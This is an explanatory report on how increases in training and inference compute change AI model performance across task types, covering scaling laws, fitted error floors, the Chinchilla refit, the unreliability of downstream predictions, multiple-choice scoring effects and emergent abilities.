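# How Much More Computing Power Improves AI on Different Kinds of Task: The Evidence

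## Compute, scores and the reasons a curve flattens

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Setting those numbers takes computation, and so does every answer the finished model gives. Researchers call this computation compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers have made much of their progress by using more compute, but the improvement varies enormously with the task. The same increase can take a model from failure to near perfection on one test and barely change its score on another, and no increase will let it predict a fair coin toss better than chance.

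### Where the compute goes

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The compute required, in FLOP, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) applies this approximation to a family of openly published models. A model with 10 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

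In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured this in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) for Olmo 3, a family of open models. The larger reasoning model shared about 1.12 million GPU-hours of training (hours of work by one graphics processor) with its sister model, then took about 97,000 more, mostly for reinforcement learning. Generating attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the energy in those later stages. The best split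 of a training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning seems to change with model size. In the small models of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million.

Inference is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, often measured in tokens. A developer pays for training once and for inference with every question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

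Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and it normally covers only the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that failed runs, trials and other development work took 82% of all GPU-hours for Olmo 3. A chart of performance against training compute therefore shows the result of one run, but little about how much compute it took to develop the model.

### Loss, score and return to compute

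Loss is the average error of a language model in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is its loss on that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero. The average over all tokens is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), treats better prediction as equivalent to better compression,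 since well-predicted text takes fewer bits to store.

People care about how well a model does downstream tasks, such as answering medical questions or repairing software, rather than about its loss. They usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an answer key or some other way of marking. The score is normally the percentage right. Loss and score are related, and Kaplan calls loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what a model gains at that stage.

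The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person.

The return to compute is the change in performance, on a stated scale, for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared two OpenAI charts of the reasoning model o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, or about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. Epoch AI warns against relying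 on these figures, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Another reason for its caution is that a better reinforcement-learning algorithm more than doubled the slope in a different experiment, so the return depends on the method as well as the task.

How much a task gains from compute also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose that ten times the compute lifts a model from 50% to 70% on task A and from 90% to 98% on task B. In percentage points, A gains more, 20 against 8. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, B gains more, 1.69 against 0.85. The model eliminates two fifths of its errors on A and four fifths on B. The right scale depends on the use. Someone who wants single questions answered benefits more from the gain on A. Someone who needs twenty independent steps in a row to succeed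 sees the chance of finishing rise from 12% to 67% on B, but stay below 0.1% on A.

### A power law with a floor

Researchers often find that one short formula fits their measurements over a wide range:

error = floor + k × compute^(−a)

The floor is the error the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The number k sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and a sets how fast it falls. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the error above the floor by 10^(−a).

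In an invented example, a task has an error floor of 0.10, a starting error of 0.50 and a = 0.15. The error above the floor starts at 0.40, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.71. The total error is about 0.38 after 10 times the compute, 0.30 after 100 times and 0.24 after 1,000 times. The three steps reduce the error by 12, 8 and 6 percentage points, although neither the method nor the task has changed. The formula predicts these shrinking gains from the first step, so they are not evidence that progress has hit an obstacle. Halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, which is about 100 times here and would be about 10 times with a = 0.30.

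The formula describes the middle of a curve. Zhao and Ren divide the curve into three stretches. In the first, a model with very little data does no better than a best guess. The second follows the power law, and the third is flat, near the floor. They also note that new data or a new way of training can change the floor and the slope together, so a fitted curve holds for one family of models over the measured range.

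Tasks fall into three rough families according to how their scores behave:

- On a saturating task, scores approach the top of the scale and more compute adds little.
- On an emergent task, scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise steeply.
- On a persistently hard task, scores stay low or rise slowly although compute has grown greatly.

A task's category can change over time. An emergent task is indistinguishable from a persistently hard one until its score starts to rise sharply, and a few years later it may be saturated. The scoring method also matters, because a nonlinear score can make steady improvement look like sudden emergence, as Zhao and Ren point out. In the twenty-step task above, if a model's reliability on each step climbs evenly from 70% to 98%, its score for whole tasks stays near zero for most of the climb and then rises steeply.

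### Five reasons for a flat curve

The simplest reason a curve flattens is that the score has reached its maximum, since a model cannot get more than 100% of the questions right. Researchers can check for this by setting harder questions of the same kind, timing the model, or measuring the probability it gives to the right answer. If models that tied on the old measure differ on the new one, ability was still growing but the old test could not show it.

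Errors in a benchmark's answer key can flatten a curve by lowering the highest score a model can reach. If 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95% and seems stuck there. *KAIO* (2025), which introduces a set of hard Korean questions, places this problem at scores above about 80%, where the remaining errors often come from ambiguous questions and inconsistent labels. Correcting the key and marking the same answers again tests for this. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) did so for the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Human experts changed the labels on 211 items, and on those items GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes a statistical indicator that uses the pattern of models' answers to find suspect items.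 The indicator becomes more accurate as stronger models take the test.

A third possibility is that the training method has reached its limit. In that case, researchers should change the method and keep the questions, the answer key and the available information the same. *Frontier Learning* (2026) gives a clear example from reinforcement learning. After 500 training steps, no standard method exceeded 5.5% on the harder levels of its test problems, and a chart of those methods alone would have made the task look persistently hard. A new method reached 72.6% on the hard level and 20.7% on the next level up, and extra running time did not explain the difference.

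No method helps when the needed information is missing. A model given only a person's age can predict little about where that person will live in ten years, and a larger model given only the age will do no better. One way to test whether missing information is the limit is to add information and see whether the error falls. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this limit in a theorem. It divides the error that remains for an ideal predictor into a resolvable part, which more context can reduce, and a subjective part, which more context does not change. More parameters and more training data change neither part.

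The last reason a curve flattens is chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they produce quite different outcomes. Such a system has a predictability limit, a time beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. One test for chaos is to measure the starting state more accurately, which should extend the useful range of the forecast only slightly. If errors double every two days, for example, halving the initial error adds two days. When the problem is missing information instead, one new fact can be enough to determine the answer.

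Several of these causes can act at once, and the five tests are better at confirming a cause than at ruling one out. If correcting the answer key raises the scores, errors in the key had lowered them. The third cause is hard to exclude because the next training method may succeed even if a new one has just failed to raise the scores. People also confuse this cause with a limit of nature more easily than any of the others.

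### Fitted floors and irreducible uncertainty

Irreducible uncertainty is the error that even the best predictor would make with only the given information. An error floor is a number estimated by fitting a curve for one method and one kind of data. In theory the two can coincide. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* divides a language model's expected loss exactly into the uncertainty in the text itself and a reducible remainder. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating the fitted floor as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model could remove. However, a curve fitted over a limited range cannot reliably estimate this entropy.

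The invented task above shows why. Its errors at the first four budgets are hard to tell apart from those of a curve with no floor and a smaller exponent, 0.105.

| Compute, relative to the start | Error with a floor of 0.10 | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.383 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.308 |
| 1,000 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.057 |

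Only one of the two curves has a limit, at 10%, but over a thousandfold range they differ by at most about one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions.

Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, ran the same kind of check systematically. He simulated curves whose true floor was zero, with the number and spread of measurements typical of published work, and fitted the standard formula to them. The fitted floor made up between 1% and 98% of the error, depending only on the shape of the curve. In 117 published curves relating error to training compute, model size and other resources, the fitted floor's median share of the error was 96%, a figure that simulated curves with no floor could also produce. The published floors may still be real, but curves of this length cannot establish them.

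Later scores have also exceeded fitted limits. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) fitted ceilings to the early part of score curves on six benchmarks and compared them with later scores. Those scores passed the ceiling 27% of the time, when the intended error rate was 5%. Adding constraints to the fit and requiring at least eight data points cut this to 2.4% over the next few steps. A careful fit can therefore be a fair guide to the near future, but it does not establish a permanent limit.

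Even a well-measured floor may come from the method or the data rather than the task. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) found that typical floors differed between model families. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines the floor on a test set as the lowest loss a model can reach after training on a particular body of text, so a different body of text may give a different floor. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) argued that the floors in its own fits did not come from ambiguity in the tasks.

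The floor on text-prediction loss is unknown for the largest models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's post lists this as one of four difficulties with using loss to set limits on AI development. Recent history is a reason to be cautious about guessing the floor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year, and an observer in 2025 might well have thought it was approaching a floor. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, so the nearly flat stretch was not a floor. The chart plots loss against date, not against training FLOP as Raschka would prefer, so it does not show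 how much of the change came from more compute and how much from better data or methods.

Different outcomes among identical cases are stronger evidence of irreducible uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical medical records and 300 of them fall ill within the year. Any person or model that predicts yes or no from the record alone, giving identical records the same answer, will be wrong about at least 300 patients. More compute cannot reduce that number unless the records also gain new information.

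## Training experiments on which tasks improve with loss

The most direct way to measure the effect of compute is a sweep, in which researchers train many models by the same method and vary only model size and the amount of training text. They then fit a formula to the smaller runs and check it against a larger one. This has worked fairly well for loss since 2020, but it works much less often for scores on individual tasks, partly because of how tests convert a model's probabilities into scores.

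### Two laws for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as neither model size nor data limited the gains from the other, loss followed a power law, proportional to N^(−0.076) for N parameters, D^(−0.095) for D tokens and C^(−0.050) for training compute C. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and 100 times the compute cut it by about 21%. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. The formulas included no minimum loss above zero, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their data, though they noted that the loss had to flatten before it reached zero.

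They also advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers normally lower towards the end of a run. The earlier study had used one fixed schedule for every run, so a model stopped early still had a high learning rate, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

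Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Their formula for the loss L adds a floor:

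L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to the limited amount of training text. E is the floor, a fitted number like the other four constants.

### How much of the loss is left to remove

The published constants contained errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the graphics file of a chart in the 2022 paper. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The 2022 paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. One published margin of error was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants implied that a model on Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained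 on 20. The new fit gives about 20, in line with the two other methods in the 2022 paper.

With the original constants unrounded, the formula is

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

and with the new ones it is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For Chinchilla, the new fit gives a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075. E makes up 92% of the total loss of 1.974. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget, because α and β are nearly equal. A developer with 100 times the compute would therefore use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The size and data terms would fall to 0.037 and 0.032, and the loss to 1.886. The part of the loss above E would shrink by 56%, but the total by only 4.4%. Perplexity would fall from 7.2 to 6.6,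 and E corresponds to a perplexity of 6.2.

The table repeats the calculation in hundredfold steps of compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Loss, new fit | Share of E, new fit | Loss, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10^19 | 2.627 | 69% | 2.628 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 2.173 | 84% | 2.154 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 | 92% | 1.921 |
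| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.886 | 96% | 1.806 |

Under the new fit, successive steps cut the loss by 17%, 9% and 4%, whereas the 2020 formula predicts a 21% cut at every step. The two versions of the Chinchilla formula agree to within 0.02 in the top two rows, which lie in or near the range of the experiments. They differ by 0.08 in the bottom row, where the original constants predict a loss of 1.806, below the new fit's lower limit of 1.817.

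E also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to training runs on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and gets an E of about 1.87. How a model's developers split text into tokens also affects E, since loss is an average per token.

The remaining few percent still matter. By the new fit, Gopher's loss should be about 2.000 and Chinchilla's 1.974. The gap is only 0.026, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, although small differences in training method may also have contributed. Most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with physics or law, so a large improvement on the few that do barely changes the average loss.

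### From loss to the average task

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) built a testbed of 104 models for linking loss to task scores. The models have 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on three collections of text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They used small runs to predict the loss of models that took 300 times as much compute.

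To get from loss to tasks, they plotted the models' average error on a group of tests against their loss on C4 and found that one curve described it well:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a very poor model, and k and γ are fitted constants. On this curve, each equal drop in loss reduces error by more than the one before, which partly offsets the shrinking gains in loss in the table above. The curve also implies a lowest possible task error, ε − k × e^(−γE), so any mistake in E makes that figure wrong too.

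A prediction then takes two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to error. Gadre and colleagues used runs totaling 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Training that model took about 20 times as much compute as those runs. Calibrating the step from loss to error took about 1,000 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, compared with about 100 hours for loss alone.

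Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a pool of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had already beaten chance by 10 points, to measure signal rather than noise. This is sensible for testing a forecasting method, but it leaves out every task on which small models show no ability yet. Gadre and colleagues also acknowledge that errors on individual tasks can be hard to predict.

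### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the full pool and examined the tasks one by one. They asked whether the score followed a straight line once they had put the loss through a simple transformation, such as exponentiating it. It did so on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the tasks into six categories:

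- **Predictable:** the score improves along the line.
- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction along the way.
- **Noisy:** the score improves, but with wide scatter.
- **Trendless:** the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the task is emergent, so an S-shaped curve fits better than a line.

The 39% describes how often a developer with models of this size could have fitted a line to the results for a particular task and trusted it. It is not an estimate for tasks in general, because the 46 tasks were not chosen at random and all the models were small by current standards. Their scores on MMLU, for instance, were close to chance, so the lack of a trend may only mean that the ability had not yet begun to appear. The figure also excludes the noisy and breakthrough tasks, even though models do improve on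 them.

The relationship between loss and task performance can depend on which text is used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, which consists of questions asked in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which group did better at a given loss. The models and their answers were the same in each comparison. The results probably changed because a model that has read little code has a high loss on code however well it handles English, which shifts its whole curve toward higher loss.

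Details of the test matter as well. Lourie and colleagues compared the testbed with a second sweep, by Magnusson and colleagues, on ten tasks that both had used. Three of them behaved differently:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the testbed, where the questions had fewer answer options, but followed a clean trend in the second sweep.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second sweep showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The wider range in the testbed revealed one.
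- On MMLU, scores rose in both sweeps, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed greatly.

They excluded another task, SIQA, from their analysis because the testing software had contained wrong answers for it. A reader of any one of these charts could easily have mistaken a feature of the set-up for a property of the task.

Lourie and colleagues point out that their evidence comes from only two projects, which may share unnoticed biases. They also describe the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better measurement might overcome. The BoolQ result supports this, since including a wider range of models was enough to reveal the trend.

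### Why a multiple-choice score can fall as loss improves

Many of these tests are multiple-choice, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason why such scores are hard to predict. They followed the calculation of a score from beginning to end:

1. The model gives a probability to the text of the right answer, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of this probability improves steadily with compute.
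2. The testing program discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. The right answer's share now depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too.
3. The program marks the question correct if the right answer has the largest share. A tiny change in the shares can now change the mark from 0 to 1, and a large change may have no effect.

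An invented example shows what can happen between a smaller model and a larger one.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Right answer's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | correct |
| Larger | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | incorrect |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, so the loss on that answer falls from 3.22 to 2.53. But it has also learned that option A is a plausible thing to write, and it gets the question wrong because it gives A an even higher probability. The right answer has 40% of the probability on the four options, which would have been enough if the other 60% were spread evenly over the three wrong ones.

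Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the result across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. After the rescaling in step 2, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the marking in step 3 lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The Brier score, a smoother measure, did not solve the problem, because it adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the correct answer and so still depends on the wrong options.

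Adding more questions does not average the problem away. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the mark changes if the second option was already nearly as probable as the right answer, but not if both were improbable. The average probability of wrong answers across a whole test is therefore a poor guide to the score, and a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some hope for this, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. However, for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether anyone can forecast it.

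The successful forecast by Gadre and colleagues is the best evidence against this pessimism, but both results can be true. When scores are averaged across 17 tasks, an unexpectedly good score on one can offset an unexpectedly bad score on another. The forecast average can be right to within one point even if the forecast for one task is 10 points too high and the forecast for another is 10 points too low. An accurate average is good enough for a developer choosing between two ways of training a model, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the next model will be able to do a particular task.

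The mechanism also applies only to multiple-choice tests. When a model writes a program or a proof, there is no short list of wrong answers, so irregular scores on such tasks need another explanation.

### Error floors on visual tasks

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, adapted the Chinchilla formula to them and fitted it to the share of wrong answers instead of the loss:

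error = floor + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the number of parameters in the language part of the model, and R is the number of tokens that represent the image. Zhao and colleagues used data from 26 released models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, drawn from five series, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. They divided the questions into perception tasks, such as reading a detail, and reasoning tasks, such as comparing parts of a scene, and made 40 separate fits.

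Most fits had a floor at or near zero, and the median floor was 0.001 for both reasoning and perception, the lowest value the fitting program allowed. The mean floors were higher, at 0.155 for reasoning and 0.073 for perception. Taken literally, these means imply that larger models and more image tokens would still leave about 16% of reasoning questions and 7% of perception questions wrong. But the means are high because 5 of the 15 reasoning fits and 5 of the 25 perception fits had floors of 0.20 or more.

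The high floors do not seem to be limits set by the questions, because such a limit would be the same for every series of models that takes the test. On MME-RealWorld, a benchmark of real-world scenes, the floor for both kinds of task combined was 0.46 for the InternVL3.5 series but 0.001 for InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Some floors are also very uncertain. On TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning, the estimate for Qwen3-VL was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.52. The estimates also depend on the fitting rules. When Zhao and colleagues allowed the exponents a narrower range, the InternVL3.5 floor fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

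The study used models that others had trained. Within a released series, a larger model may also have a better vision component or different training data, and each series has only four to six sizes. The floors are best read as the error that a particular series seemed to approach as model size increased. They do not directly measure the effect of training compute, which does not appear in the formula.

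The results for individual questions are more informative. Zhao and colleagues followed each question through all the model sizes and image resolutions in a series. In 31% of these cases, the models answered correctly less than a fifth of the time. To check that this was not chance, they picked out such cases using half of the size and resolution settings, then measured accuracy on the other half. It was only 7% to 9%. The questions had between two and eleven options, so random guessing would score at least 9%. The models must therefore have kept choosing particular wrong options, which fits the mechanism Schaeffer and colleagues describe. The models may misread the image in the same way at every size, or the answer key may be wrong.

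About 18% of the questions that all five series attempted fell into this group in every series. These questions are more likely to reflect a limit that today's vision-language models share, though a new method could still solve them.

### From small sweeps to frontier models

The largest run in the testbed of Gadre and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, using about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took nearly 80 times as much compute, and developers have since used far more. Applying the results of a sweep to a frontier model therefore means extrapolating a curve far beyond its data.

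Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how risky it is to extrapolate loss. They took four published sets of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, and searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread came from poor fitting, since the usual procedure left a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial data set, two fits within 1% of the minimum still disagreed by a factor of 75. The factors are large partly because the curves are nearly flat at that point, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

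The formula may also be slightly wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best loss at each level of compute deviated slightly from a power law, so small models gave different projections from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the target's compute got further from that of the fitted runs. Another formula, from *Skaling* (2026), combines elements of the 2020 and 2022 laws. Its errors on distant predictions were about six times smaller when it was fitted to a limited selection of runs, but the improvement was only about 6% with the full set.

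The supply of text is another difficulty. The formula assumes that a model reads each text once, but Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and its main web collection 1.24 times. Training on the 14 trillion tokens in the bottom row of the table above would take ten times as much text, and repeated text may help less than the formula assumes.

A sweep also holds the training method fixed, whereas frontier developers change the data and the design of the model from one generation to the next, add reinforcement learning, and let the model compute for longer before it answers. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own models combine the effects of all such changes in pretraining. A sweep measures only what more parameters and more text would do if nothing else changed. The obvious next experiment for a task that looks trendless at 7 billion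 parameters would be a sweep at frontier scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once.

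## Tasks that improve abruptly, late or in reverse

On an emergent task, small models show no trend from which to forecast how larger ones will perform. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. One is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improve sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improve sharply at about 10^23 FLOP, with 68 billion parameters. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data might lower it.

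People can easily mistake a flat curve for a limit of the method. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying a different one. PaLM, a later Google model without the suggested changes, beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the compute.

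### What the scoring rule explains

Wei and colleagues also found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer was already improving at model sizes where the score stayed flat. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, based a general explanation of abrupt improvement on this kind of gap. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with size. Scoring by exact match on all L tokens gives about p^L, while counting wrong tokens gives about L × (1 − p), which changes linearly with p. An invented example with five-digit answers shows the difference.

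| Chance of getting each digit right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

A test with 100 questions would most likely give the first model a score of zero, although it gets one digit in five right.

The three researchers tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped as the models grew, but performance improved smoothly when the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, at most 5 of 39 metrics showed any jumps, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for over 92% of the cases that a human reviewer had labelled emergent.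 The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in networks that reconstruct images. These networks improved smoothly with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when a reconstruction counted only if its error was below a cutoff.

The paper says that it does not rule out emergent abilities. The jump also still matters when the underlying improvement is smooth. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right, so for that person the ability does arrive abruptly. The smoother measure is useful to forecasters because it starts to improve before the jump.

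### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested them at intervals during training. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than random guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose, regardless of model size. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (similar questions in Chinese), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems).

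On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues still found the turning point when they replaced all-or-nothing marking with the probability of the right answer. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. This smooth improvement came from the weaker models becoming less confident in their guesses, not from any knowledge of the answers. Some of the jumps that disappeared under the Brier score in the 2023 study may have done so for the same reason. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

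Average performance can also stay flat while results on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a modified Brier score that depends only on the right answer's share of the probability a model assigns to the listed options. As compute increased, results on the hardest questions worsened and then improved, while results on the easiest improved, worsened and improved again. The early changes roughly cancelled out, and the average began to improve sharply when results on the easy questions started to improve for the second time.

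One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right answer an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options. One of the two options they preferred, at 29%, would have been right without the "doesn't". These models had learned some physics but not how to handle the negation.

Wu and Lo rated difficulty by the results of models below the threshold, so part of the gap between the groups at small sizes is built in, although that does not obviously explain the bends. They also used the pattern to forecast the jump, fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, then averaging the two. The method captured the rise on three datasets, but they had already located each threshold by eye using the larger models' scores, which would not be available in a real forecast.

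The table shows which jumps survived.

| Task | Smoother measure | Jump | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit addition, written answers | Token edit distance | disappears | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| BIG-Bench tasks with LaMDA models | Brier score | disappears | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Questions in Persian | Modified Brier score | disappears | Wu and Lo |
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | Modified Brier score | remains | Wu and Lo |
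| C-Eval | Probability of right answer | remains | Du and colleagues |
| MMLU | Probability of right answer; modified Brier score | remains | Du and colleagues; Wu and Lo |

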